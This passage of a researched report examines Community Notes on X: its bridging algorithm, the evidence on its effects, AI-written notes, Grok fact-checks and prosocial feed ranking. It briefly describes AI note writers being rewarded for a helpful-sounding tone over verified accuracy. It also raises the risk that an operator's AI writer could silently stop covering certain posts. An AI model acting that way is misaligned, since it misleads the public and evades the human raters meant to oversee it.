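Wihbey proposed chatbot referees as a gentler alternative to removing posts, but calls having large platforms run many of these bots centrally "highly ethically complicated". Moderators of some Discord and Reddit communities already experiment with AI helpers, which small communities can choose and replace themselves. A platform's referee would apply one company's standard of politeness to everyone, and that company could also suspend the users its bot was talking to.

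Foote's participants had similar worries, even though they had volunteered. Several complained that the chatbot didn't know enough about the argument to judge their comment. One accused it of "controlling our thoughts via controlling our speech".

Twitter's prompt was already a modest, platform-run referee. The author saw it in private, before the message could hurt anyone, and was free to send the message anyway, which authors usually did. A platform that wants a referee should start with this kind of prompt, because the evidence for it is better than for public rebukes and a mistaken prompt delays the author by only a few seconds.

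Rieger and Haim would rather people answer hate publicly themselves, with AI supplying facts and easing the emotional strain, because a reply means more when a person has chosen to make it. bidt's *The role of AI in counterspeech*, based on a workshop in Munich, suggests that such tools could help inexperienced people decide whether to respond and what to write. Bethencourt, Connors and Schirch (2025) report in *Tending to the Digital Commons* that researchers at the University of Notre Dame are collecting replies by trained experts to improve the drafts that chatbots produce.

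Bots that reply on their own may also affect whether other people speak up. In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked people who opposed hate speech but usually kept quiet to read a bot's replies. These participants generally found the bot credible but its reasoning shallow. A good reply encouraged some to join in, while others felt that the bot had already spoken for them. A bad reply put some people off and provoked others into stepping in. A drafting tool carries less of this risk, because nothing appears until a person decides to post it.

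## How does Community Notes choose which corrections to show, and do they work?

Community Notes puts corrections on the false post itself. A correction posted as a reply competes with every other reply, and many readers won't scroll far enough to see it. Twitter began testing the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch and rolled it out to the general public in October 2022. Volunteers called contributors write short notes, usually with a link to a source, and rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm uses the ratings to choose which notes everyone sees.

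The algorithm favours notes that people with opposing views both find helpful. People share a post much less once a note appears on it. But most posts that contributors try to correct never get a note, and when one does appear, the post has usually already done much of its spreading.

### From counting votes to bridging

Twitter's first rule accepted a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which contributors tended to rate notes by political allies as helpful and notes by opponents as unhelpful. The rule therefore worked badly, because a note could pass just because more people from one political side had rated it.

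Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the replacement, which they developed at Twitter and which X still uses in a modified form. It tries to predict every rating with one formula:

Predicted rating = general average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The general average reflects how readily contributors as a whole call notes helpful, and leniency reflects how far a rater departs from that. Each rater and note has a position on a viewpoint axis that runs from negative to positive. Multiplying a rater's position by a note's gives a positive number if they are on the same side, which raises the predicted rating, and a negative number if they are on opposite sides, which lowers it. The model attributes praise that neither leniency nor a shared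 viewpoint can explain to the note's helpfulness.

The software has no data on anyone's politics. It starts with rough values for every rater and note, compares its predictions with the actual ratings, and adjusts the values to shrink the errors. Engineers call this matrix factorisation because the ratings form a huge, mostly empty table (a matrix), which the model rebuilds from a few numbers for each rater and note. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that the axis closely tracks political leaning, with left-leaning raters at the negative end and right-leaning raters at the positive end.

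Only the helpfulness term determines a note's status. In the original version, a note appeared on the post if it scored at least 0.40 and was marked not helpful if it scored −0.08 or lower. Notes with scores in between needed more ratings.

### Two notes with the same share of votes

Suppose 100 people rate each of two notes. Left-wing raters are all at −1 on the axis and right-wing raters are all at +1, and the general average plus leniency is 0.3 for every rater.

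| | "Helpful" from the left | "Helpful" from the right | Share helpful | Note's position | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 88 of 88 | 0 of 12 | 88% | −0.5 | 0.20 |
| Note B | 44 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 88% | 0 | 0.58 |

For Note A, the formula has to produce 1 for the left and 0 for the right:

- Left: 0.3 + helpfulness − position = 1
- Right: 0.3 + helpfulness + position = 0

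Adding the two lines gives 0.6 + 2 × helpfulness = 1, so Note A's helpfulness is 0.20. Both camps gave Note B an average of 0.88, so viewpoint explains none of its rating and its helpfulness is 0.88 − 0.3 = 0.58. Both notes would have passed the old rule, but only Note B passes the new threshold.

In this example, the score depends on the average rating within each camp, regardless of which camp supplied more raters. A note that every left-wing rater likes would also need at least 40% of right-wing raters to rate it "helpful".

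### Why a handful of ratings is not enough

The example leaves out a penalty for large values, which the software adds to its total error because many different values would fit a small number of ratings equally well. Adding this penalty, called regularisation, keeps each value close to zero unless the ratings provide good evidence for moving it. Wojcik and colleagues made the penalty five times heavier on helpfulness (0.15) than on the positions (0.03), so the model explains ratings by viewpoint as far as it can before it uses helpfulness.

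Suppose only the 88 left-wing raters had seen Note A. Their ratings are 0.7 above the baseline of 0.3, but the ratings don't show whether the note is good or just left-wing. The algorithm uses the split with the smallest penalty, which assigns about 0.58 of the 0.7 to viewpoint and 0.12 to helpfulness, so the note stays hidden.

Regularisation also holds back notes that both camps like but few people have rated. Li and Bakker explain that the penalty on a note's helpfulness stays the same however many ratings it gets, while the evidence pushing the score up grows with each one. For example, suppose a note's ratings average 0.5 above what the model would otherwise predict, and the penalty is 2.5 times the square of the score. (Both numbers are invented.) The best-fitting score is then:

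Score = 0.5 × number of ratings ÷ (number of ratings + 2.5)

A note scores 0.33 with five ratings, 0.40 with ten and 0.47 with forty, even when the raters are equally enthusiastic each time. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the effective minimum on X is about ten ratings. Wojcik and colleagues made the scoring this cautious because they thought showing a bad note was worse than missing a good one.

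The original system scored notes twice. After the first round, it dropped contributors whose early ratings had matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, and note writers whose own notes had done badly. This filter removed about half of all raters from the second round. It should keep out vandals and careless raters, but it also excludes people who often disagree with the consensus for good reasons.

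X now runs several variations of the model and reconciles their results. By March 2025, according to X's documentation, every note that qualified had to wait at least 30 minutes before appearing, and up to three hours if another model predicted that it would stop qualifying. The wait prevents notes from appearing and then vanishing, but it delays them when a post may be spreading fastest.

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, criticise the model for giving all raters equal influence on a note's quality score once it has accounted for viewpoint. This slows consensus and leaves the scores vulnerable to noisy or strategic raters. The journalism review CJR has reported that groups can get an accurate note taken down by coordinating their ratings.

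### Are the notes accurate, and do readers believe them?

Wojcik's team showed Twitter users potentially misleading tweets and added notes for some users, chosen at random. In an April 2022 survey, people who saw a note were 26% less likely to agree with the tweet's main claim. The effect did not detectably differ between Democrats and Republicans.

In an earlier survey, the figure was 41% for notes chosen by the new method and 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. But Twitter used that survey to pick the best of several algorithms, and the top scorer in such a comparison tends to look better than it really is, so the 26% figure is more reliable. The new method's notes also had broader appeal, with helpfulness ratings about 10 percentage points higher than the alternatives among Republicans and 3 points higher among Democrats.

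The result depended on the question. When the survey asked whether the tweet was accurate, the notes made no clear difference. Wojcik and colleagues suspect some people accept that a tweet's factual claim is wrong but still call the tweet accurate because they feel it expresses a larger truth.

Notes that political opponents agree on seem to be accurate on at least one subject, though agreement doesn't prove that a note is true. In a study cited by Miller and colleagues, Allen and colleagues checked a sample of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines and found 97% entirely accurate. This is a favourable test because note writers can draw on years of published medical evidence, whereas they have much less evidence for a story that is an hour old.

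A false note can also do damage without passing the threshold. In October 2025, an AI-written draft note wrongly claimed that a news clip of a protest in Boston was from 2017. Only some users could see the draft, and it was never approved. But according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), screenshots of it spread, and US Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them, which he later deleted.

### Do notes slow the spread of a false post?

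Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, collected 237,677 English posts on which contributors had proposed notes between October 2022 and June 2024. They matched each post whose note appeared with a similar post that never got one, and compared changes in reposts. Over the 12 hours after a note appeared, the post got 62% fewer reposts than it otherwise would have. The reduction grew from 39% in the first hour to 68% in the twelfth.

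Other teams have found somewhat smaller effects. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that reposts fell by 46%, according to Miller and colleagues, and a third study reviewed by Mohammadi and colleagues put the fall at nearly 50%. These studies did not assign notes at random, so notes may have appeared on posts that were about to fade anyway. But Twitter's early trial varied who saw the notes, and people who saw them were 25% to 34% less likely to like or share the post.

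The 62% figure covers only reposts made after a note appears. Chuai and colleagues estimate that notes reduced total reposts over a post's first 36 hours by an average of 15.3%. The total falls by less because a note can't affect reposts made before it appears. If a post has already had three quarters of its reposts by then, a 62% cut to the remaining quarter reduces the total by 15.5%.

The posts typically received half of those reposts within about six hours, by which time only 13.5% of the successful notes had appeared. The median note appeared 18 hours after the post. Chuai and colleagues estimate that total reposts would have fallen by 53% if every note had appeared two hours after the post. Showing notes sooner would therefore reduce reposts more than making them more persuasive.

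Part of the delay comes from reaching agreement rather than finding the facts. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study of 2.2 million posts in which 99.3% of the misleading ones received a debunking reply within two hours, while a note took about 24 hours on average. The correction was usually already in the replies, but contributors still had to write it up as a note and persuade people on both sides to endorse it.

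People are also more likely to delete a post when a note appears on it. In Chuai's data, they deleted 17.3% of posts with a visible note and 9.8% of the others. The two groups of posts might differ in other ways, so Chuai and colleagues also compared posts whose notes scored just above the 0.40 cutoff with posts whose notes scored just below it. The odds of deletion were about twice as high for posts just above the cutoff.

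Neither X nor Meta automatically reduces the reach of a post with a note, according to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025). The fall in reposts must therefore start with readers who decide not to share, though the ranking may then amplify the drop by showing a less popular post to fewer people.

Notes are less effective in some of the cases that matter most. They cut later reposts of political posts by 58%, compared with 64% for other posts, and later reposts of verified accounts' posts by 59%, compared with 74% for unverified accounts.

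Notes can also make a conversation more hostile. In another study that Mohammadi and colleagues review, anger in replies rose by 13.2% and moral outrage by 16.0% after a note appeared, with larger effects on political posts. Some of that anger may be justified, since readers have just learned that someone misled them. But a platform that judged notes by the toxicity of replies would count such notes as failures, and one that ranked posts by predicted replies could promote the noted post. People whose posts receive notes don't necessarily lose followers either. One study found that they often gained followers, particularly if they had few to begin with, while another found no meaningful loss.

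### How many posts get a note?

Contributors wrote 1.6 million notes in the programme's first four years, to January 2025. Mohammadi and colleagues found that only 8.3% of them reached "helpful" status, while 87.7% still needed more ratings. *More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published* (Chopra, 2025) reports on a study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas. The study found that the share of English notes that appeared fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025, while the share of Spanish notes that appeared rose from 3.6% to 7.1%.

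The institute also found that notes took an average of 14 days to appear in 2025, down from more than 100 in 2022. Even 14 days is far longer than the delays in the other studies, but the studies cover different notes and periods, and a few very late notes can greatly raise an average. Chuai's median of 18 hours is probably a better guide to the typical successful note.

Many notes should stay hidden, so the figure of over 90% is not a failure rate, although critics often quote it as one. Some notes duplicate another note on the same post. Others argue that the post needs no note at all, which is so common that contributors write "NNN", for "Note Not Needed". One account that looked automated submitted more than 43,000 notes about cryptocurrency scams, and 3.1% of them appeared.

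Counting posts is more informative. Of the posts on which someone proposed a note, 13.55% got one that the public could see. Some of the rest were probably accurate, so we can't tell exactly how many misleading posts went uncorrected. These figures also leave out the many misleading posts on which no one proposed a note.

Many notes get too few ratings. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer than ten, which in practice is too few for a note to be shown. A small group of contributors does most of the rating, and they focus mostly on a few posts. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes on X, which increases the number of notes, but human contributors still have to rate them.

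### The hardest cases are the most divisive

More ratings won't help when the raters disagree. The post with the most proposed notes in the four-year dataset was Donald Trump's August 2023 post of his police mugshot, with a caption alleging election interference. Users proposed 90 notes for it, and none reached "helpful" status.

Mohammadi and colleagues also cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election never appeared. Other researchers have found that accurate notes are less likely to appear on more polarising subjects.

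The formula makes it hard to avoid withholding true notes that divide the two camps. If one camp praises a true note and the other rejects it, the formula places the note far along the viewpoint axis and gives it a low helpfulness score. A false note that flatters one camp gets the same result. The ratings don't distinguish the two, so a lower threshold would let through more of both. X could separate them only by adding another judge of accuracy, which would give up the neutrality that makes the notes acceptable to both sides.

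Community Notes is therefore best suited to posts that people can agree are false once they see the evidence, such as a fake photograph or an old video with a new caption. In Mohammadi's classification of English notes, about 38,000 flagged manipulated or AI-generated media, but politics was the most common subject, with about 105,000. Contributors therefore do much of their work where it is least likely to succeed.

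### Meta, TikTok and YouTube

Meta, TikTok and YouTube have all adopted similar systems, according to Miller and colleagues. Meta's decision to end professional fact-checking in the United States made its version the most controversial. Meta confirms on its *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, that notes have replaced the US fact-checking programme on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It is also testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, where fact-checkers will keep working until Meta is confident that the system works well.

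Meta's notes can have up to 500 characters and must include a link. As on X, a note appears only if people who have disagreed in the past both find it helpful, and the note doesn't limit the post's reach. Contributors' ratings count only after they have rated ten notes. Meta also notifies some people who reposted a post, commented on it or requested a note before the note appeared. These notifications could reach some of the people a late note would otherwise miss. Advertisements can't receive notes.

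There are good arguments for using volunteers. Professional fact-checkers are few, and a thorough investigation can take days. Chuai and colleagues cite surveys in which half of American adults, and 70% of Republicans, thought fact-checkers were biased. Volunteers also tend to check posts from influential accounts, while professionals more often check less prominent ones, but this difference is a reason to have both.

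*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people trusted notes more than labels such as "Checked by fact-checkers", whatever their politics. But the labels gave no explanation, so people may have trusted the notes more because the notes gave reasons, and the experiment can't show that people trust volunteers more than professionals.

Volunteers also rely on professional fact-checkers. About one note in twenty cites a fact-checking source, and the share is higher on sensitive topics. This figure understates their reliance, because a contributor can learn the facts from a fact-check and then link to the original document. If platforms stop paying for fact-checking and less of it gets done, notes on complicated claims will probably take longer to appear or get worse. This could happen on X as well as Meta.

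Almost all the evidence on whether notes work comes from X, because X publishes both its algorithm and the data behind it. By December 2025, Meta and TikTok had published neither their algorithms nor their notes and ratings, as researchers complained in a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Meta promises transparency on its page and says it is still working out how best to share the information. Until it does, outsiders can't tell what share of misleading Facebook posts get a note, how long the notes take, or whether they cover more or less than the fact-checkers did.

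## What happens when AI writes the corrections?

AI can find a false post, research it and write the Community Note correcting it, leaving only the rating to volunteers. X admitted the first AI note writer on 2 September 2025, and by May 2026 AI was writing about half of the notes the public saw.

AI's share of proposed notes rose from 0.2% in September 2025 to 12.7% in March 2026, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the American think tank R Street Institute. Its share of the notes that X displayed was higher, at 11% in December and about 18% in early January, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. By mid-May that share averaged 53.6% over a week, according to *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, a tracker that also counts notes written jointly by AI and people.

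According to figures from Miller and colleagues, who run the programme at X, 59% of posts with a visible note in June 2026 had one written by AI. By late September, X was displaying 86% more notes a day than just before the first AI writer was introduced. AI notes carry a label that raters can see, and they must pass the same test as human notes.

### How an AI writer gets in

Anyone can build an AI writer that receives posts from X and sends back notes through the AI Note Writer API. The writer must first pass three automatic tests on its latest 50 notes. At least 95% of the notes need working links, and at least 98% must pass a classifier for harassment and abuse. The third test uses a model trained on past ratings to predict whether people will find a note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. None of the tests checks whether the notes are true.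 Of the 65 accounts that started this process, 32 went on to submit notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active in June 2026.

After that, an AI writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate:

Hit rate = (notes displayed − notes rejected) ÷ all notes counted

If raters approve 15 of a writer's last 100 notes, reject 5 and leave 80 undecided, its hit rate is 10%. The quota rises much faster than the hit rate:

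| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

An AI writer's daily limit also can't exceed five times its recent daily output, which prevents it from jumping straight to a high quota. If raters reject three of its last five notes that got a verdict, the limit drops to five a day. Human writers face a much easier standard. Among human notes that received a verdict or at least ten ratings, raters approved 10.4% and rejected 9%, for a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record could submit only about five notes a day.

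A writer with a better record also gets access to more posts and sees them sooner. The smallest feed has about 430 posts a day that several users have asked contributors to check. The largest has about 24,000, including posts that a single user has questioned, for instance by asking Grok whether they are true. To use the largest feed, a writer needs at least 100 more displayed notes than rejected ones over the past 90 days. The typical post is ten hours old when it reaches the smallest feed and three hours old when it reaches the largest.

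### The company's own writer

The biggest user of this channel is Community Writer, which Miller's team built and runs under the same quotas as outsiders. It works in five stages:

1. A model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a displayed note, using the post's text, its engagement and its author's history. In the largest feed it discards about five posts in six.
2. Two versions of Grok search the web and X, then write up to three drafts each or decline to write one. One version has had extra training on Community Notes data, so that it writes the kind of note that people have found helpful.
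3. Other models pick the best drafts and try to weed out those likely to fail. One compares each draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. Another looks at screenshots of the post and the cited pages to check that a source really contains the picture or video in question.
4. If a note hasn't qualified after one hour, and again after three, the system drafts a new version. It submits the new version only if it differs meaningfully from the old one.
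5. Every minute, a model checks the incoming ratings and deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

Over four weeks in June 2026, the largest feed contained 682,889 posts. Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 of them and submitted notes on 8,981. Of those 8,981 posts, 946 got a note that the public could see.

Across all feeds, Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, but its notes received only 22% of contributors' ratings. Deletion helps explain the low share, because a deleted note stops collecting ratings. On posts where Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note that stayed up, its note came first 60% of the time.

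These figures come from the company that built the system, and they compare it with other writers working on different posts. A model that picks promising posts will raise its success rate even if its writing is no better.

### What independent studies found

The best outside test comes from Li and Bakker, who ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026. They used Grok for research and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write the note. They compared the system's 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

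Left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning raters all gave the AI notes higher ratings on average than human notes. On a scale from 0 to 100, the difference was about 10 points among left-leaning and centrist raters but only about 1 point among right-leaning ones. The fitted model suggests that the raters furthest to the right slightly preferred human notes. AI did best on health and conspiracy theories, where reliable sources are easy to find. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, probably because the system had no special tools for detecting fakes.

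The AI notes' advantage is smaller in a stricter comparison. Li and Bakker found 21,978 cases in which one person had rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. The person gave both notes the same rating in 71% of these cases, rated the AI note higher in 15.8%, and rated the human note higher in about 13%. Overall, raters judged the AI notes at least as good as the human ones.

Purnell counted every note from September 2025 to March 2026, including 31,464 by 24 AI accounts. X displayed 18% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. On political subjects the gap was wider, at 15.8% against 5.7%. Li and Bakker's raw figures point the other way, because X displayed fewer of their AI's notes than of the human notes they compared them with:

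| Study | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker, posts that their AI wrote about | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Purnell, all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |

Timing explains some of the disagreement. During Li and Bakker's test, X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's note. The typical human note collected 51 ratings and the typical AI note 22, and the scoring formula holds back notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

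The choice of posts matters too. Li and Bakker's human notes were all on posts that enough users had flagged, so there were probably many people available to rate the notes. Purnell's included notes on obscure posts and cryptocurrency spam, and few people may bother to rate those.

Purnell's human figure also includes notes that could never have succeeded. About 18% of the human notes argued that the post was *not* misleading. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, inspected X's code and confirmed that it never displays such notes. AI writers can't submit them. Leaving them out raises the human rate from 8.9% to about 11%. The AI rate is still higher, but by less than the twofold advantage Purnell reports.

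### When people edit the AI's draft

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes. A contributor with a good record flags a post, Grok drafts a note, and other contributors rate the draft and suggest changes. Grok can then write a new version. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied all 19,146 versions written by early May, on 10,600 posts.

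Human feedback improved the notes. The final version of a note scored higher on average than the first, and notes with seven or more versions improved most. Suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim were among those associated with the largest gains, while suggestions from people with extreme political positions were associated with smaller ones. Nearly 5% of suggestions simply objected to using AI in Community Notes.

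But X displayed only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9% of notes by people alone. Part of the gap may come from counting each version of a Collaborative Note separately. Even so, fewer than 4% of the posts would have had a successful Collaborative Note.

The main problem seems to be a shortage of raters. The typical Collaborative Note attracted only five, about half as many as a note needs to qualify. The system also treats each revision as a new note, and only 41% of the people who rated the first version came back to rate the second. A better draft can therefore lose the support the earlier one had. De and colleagues suggest carrying over some of the earlier ratings and inviting previous raters to return.

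These notes may also have been on harder posts. About three quarters of the posts had no other proposed note, so Collaborative Notes can still be useful despite their low success rate.

### One company, half the notes

Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, and worried that power over corrections was passing to a small group of hobbyists and researchers. But much of that power seems to belong to X, because DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that the company runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme.

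X says that AI can only propose notes and that people decide which ones appear. Keith Coleman, who runs the product at X, told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers". The company has also published Community Writer's code and prompts. These are real safeguards against slanted notes, because a note that only one side likes should not appear.

Raters are a much weaker safeguard against a missing note, because they can't approve a correction that nobody has proposed. X's software now chooses many of the posts that get a proposal. DiResta writes that X's owner, Elon Musk, often amplifies election conspiracy theories. If Community Writer quietly stopped covering his posts, raters would see nothing wrong. Volunteers and outside AI writers could fill the gap, and 30% of the posts with a visible note in June had no AI proposal. But the programme would lose about half of its visible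 notes if X switched Community Writer off.

Outsiders may find it hard to build a rival of the same size. X forbids them from using its posts or API to train a frontier model, while X itself has trained a version of Grok specifically to write notes. The rules for access to posts also favour writers with a long record of success.

Relying on one family of models also makes shared mistakes more likely. Both of Community Writer's drafting models are versions of Grok, and Li and Bakker's independent system used Grok for its research. In that study, 2.6% of the human notes also cited Grok's answers. If Grok gets a breaking story wrong, the same error could appear in an AI note, in a human note and in the answer a rater gets when asking Grok to check either one.

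### Helpful notes and true notes

Community Writer learns from ratings and uses models to predict what people will find helpful. This should usually favour accurate notes, because raters dislike errors they notice. But it also rewards a neutral tone and respectable links, which can make an error harder to notice.

The reasons raters gave in Li and Bakker's study fit this concern. The AI notes earned their higher ratings through sourcing and tone, with no sign that raters found fewer mistakes in them. Raters praised AI notes more often than human ones for good sources and criticised them less often as argumentative or speculative. But when they criticised a note, they were no less likely to call it incorrect if AI had written it (about 24% of critical ratings for AI notes and 23% for human ones).

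The AI cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% for people, who were much more likely to cite other posts on X. Its sources also scored higher on a standard rating of factual reliability. But a note can cite Reuters and still misrepresent the article. None of these studies had experts check a sample of AI notes for accuracy, which would be an inexpensive way to find out how often this happens. The earlier finding that 97% of notes about COVID-19 were accurate is based on notes written before AI writers arrived.

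The clearest weakness of AI writers so far is that they correct posts that don't need it. In R Street's data, half of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes included the complaint that the post didn't need a note, compared with 42% for human notes. One AI note correctly explained where a meme character came from, but the post was a joke. Purnell estimates that volunteers spent 6,900 hours on AI notes they considered unnecessary. One developer improved his bot by adding a stronger filter for satire and rhetoric.

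### Are the volunteers leaving?

AI notes depend on human raters, so the system could fail if AI drove people away. Volunteers may lose interest in writing notes if software writes them first, and people who stop writing may stop rating too. Indicator reported signs of fatigue among the volunteers in October 2025, when AI writers had barely started.

Purnell found no such decline in writing up to March 2026. People wrote between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month, and the data covered only part of the month with the lowest count. Miller and colleagues also argue that AI supplements human work. They point out that 42% of posts with a visible note in June had only AI notes, and infer that people saw no need for an alternative. But we would expect the same figure if volunteers had stopped bothering to write notes. To tell the two explanations apart, X could withhold AI notes from a random sample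 of posts for a few hours and count how many people write their own.

The later figures suggest that X now displays somewhat fewer notes written by people. In September 2026 it displayed 86% more notes a day than before AI writers arrived. If AI still wrote at least 52% of them, as Community Writer alone did in June, people wrote at most 48%, which is at least about a tenth fewer notes than before. This estimate combines figures from different months, and it can't show whether people were writing fewer notes or losing out to faster AI writers. Even a loss of this size would be worth accepting for 86% more notes overall, provided that the raters stay.

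Purnell suggests adding AI raters to clear the backlog. They would be trained to represent different political views, and their ratings would count less than human ones. This would ease the shortage but weaken the main safeguard that X offers its critics. If AI wrote the notes and helped approve them, an error shared by the AI writers and raters could reach the public with much less human scrutiny.

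### Asking a chatbot instead

Many people on X reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" instead of waiting for a note, and Grok answers in public. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1.67 million such requests in English to Grok and another chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

AI corrections are attractive because they are fast. Wack and Warren studied a sample of questions to Grok from January and February 2026, covering 29,294 different posts. Grok typically answered in about a minute. Only 3.3% of the posts ever had a visible note, and those notes typically appeared about seven hours after the first question.

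Grok can also help people who doubt accurate posts by confirming that the posts are accurate, which Community Notes can't do. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the questioned posts to be true. Contributors to Community Notes had written 2,981 notes vouching for posts in this sample, but X displayed none of them.

But few people see Grok's answers. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025 and found that the typical answer had been viewed 44 times. A chatbot's answer mostly helps the person who asked, so it probably slows the post's spread much less than a note does.

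It is harder to say how often the answers are right. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, X filled with AI-generated footage of strikes and recycled pictures of older wars. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) documented Grok's trouble checking this material. Indicator advises against trusting Grok on fast-moving news or images of conflict, though it accepts that the chatbot may be right more often than wrong overall.

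In the most careful comparison, Renault's team had three professional fact-checkers rate 188 posts. According to Wack and Warren, who cite the latest version of the study, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). The first figure therefore doesn't mean that Grok-3 was 58% accurate, because a human expert would have scored almost the same on these posts. The result does show that experts would disagree about many of the posts people ask about.

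Grok-3 is also an old model now. In the 2026 sample, Perplexity agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. That is reassuring, although two chatbots that search the same web can make the same mistake. Only 30% of Grok's answers named or linked to a source, which is a bigger practical problem because it left most people who asked with little to check the answer against.

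Chatbots could also divide people, which notes are designed to avoid. Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok leaned Republican, while those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. Unlike a note, a chatbot's answer doesn't need support from both sides, and each side may come to trust a different chatbot.

The evidence on whether chatbots displace notes is mixed. In a working paper described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that requests for notes, new notes, ratings and the number of contributors all fell in the three months after Grok joined X's conversations in March 2025, relative to a trend projected from the previous three months. Three months is a short basis for a trend, and anything else that changed on X that spring could have contributed to the fall. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more questions to Grok were no more or less likely to get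 a visible note, after allowing for the posts' popularity and subject. But their method compares posts with each other, so it would miss a general loss of interest in writing notes.

X has since connected the two systems. Asking Grok about a post now counts as a sign that the post may need a note, and can put it in the largest feed for AI writers. Someone who asks Grok instead of requesting a note may still prompt a correction that everyone can see, if enough volunteers remain to rate it.

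## Who should decide what counts as prosocial, and would platforms adopt it?

Prosocial ranking would give a platform's owner broader power than X has over corrections, because the owner could move any post in a feed and most readers wouldn't notice.

The best way to limit companies' power to decide what counts as prosocial is to let users choose their own ranking. But few people change their settings, so the company's default will still determine what most people see. Companies use signals other than engagement when these keep people coming back, but mostly to match users' interests or filter out clickbait.

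### Four objections

Some critics object that prosocial ranking imposes contested values on people who never agreed to them. The usual reply is that engagement ranking does this too. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM to score the X feeds of 47 Americans for 19 values that psychologists have studied in many cultures. Pleasure and novelty were the most prominent, and values focused on the self were more than twice as strong as values focused on society. The study did not compare these feeds with unranked ones, so part of this may reflect what people post.

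The reply shows that no ranking is neutral, but it doesn't justify any particular goal. Even reducing affective polarization is open to dispute. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars find little evidence linking such polarization to political violence or support for undemocratic norms. If those scholars are right, warmer feelings between parties are pleasant but protect democracy less than advocates of this goal hope.

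Another worry is that these feeds reward blandness and bury justified anger. Their designers say they want constructive conflict, and Stray and colleagues call disagreement a basic feature of democracy. But one of their two most successful rankers subtracts points for moral outrage, which can appear in a post about a police beating as well as in a partisan rant. A platform could stop penalizing outrage and still penalize insults and scapegoating, though nobody has tested whether this would reduce polarization as much.

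Critics also object to changing people's attitudes without telling them. Volunteers in the experiments had agreed to take part, but a platform's users would not have. Engagement ranking is open to the same objection, since X's algorithm shifted some political opinions. This is a reason to disclose both engagement ranking and prosocial ranking.

Companies have been tempted to hide the goal of a ranking change. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which summarises a workshop of 18 people, most of them from large platforms, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) note that a company can test survey questions until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation. Users who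 learned this could reasonably feel deceived. An honest platform would tell users the goal and let them turn the ranking off. We don't know whether the effects would persist if users were told, because the experiments didn't tell participants which ranking they had.

The most serious danger is censorship. Changing a few words could turn a prompt that detects support for political violence into one that detects criticism of the president, and the affected users might never find out. But an owner who wants to hide critics' posts can do so under any ranking formula, so keeping engagement ranking offers little protection. Dividing control over ranking and moderation among more parties would help more. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes the case for "middleware", outside services that rank or moderate a platform's posts. Its supporters argue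 that governments can pressure a handful of companies more easily than thousands of independent services.

### Platforms, crowds, laws and users

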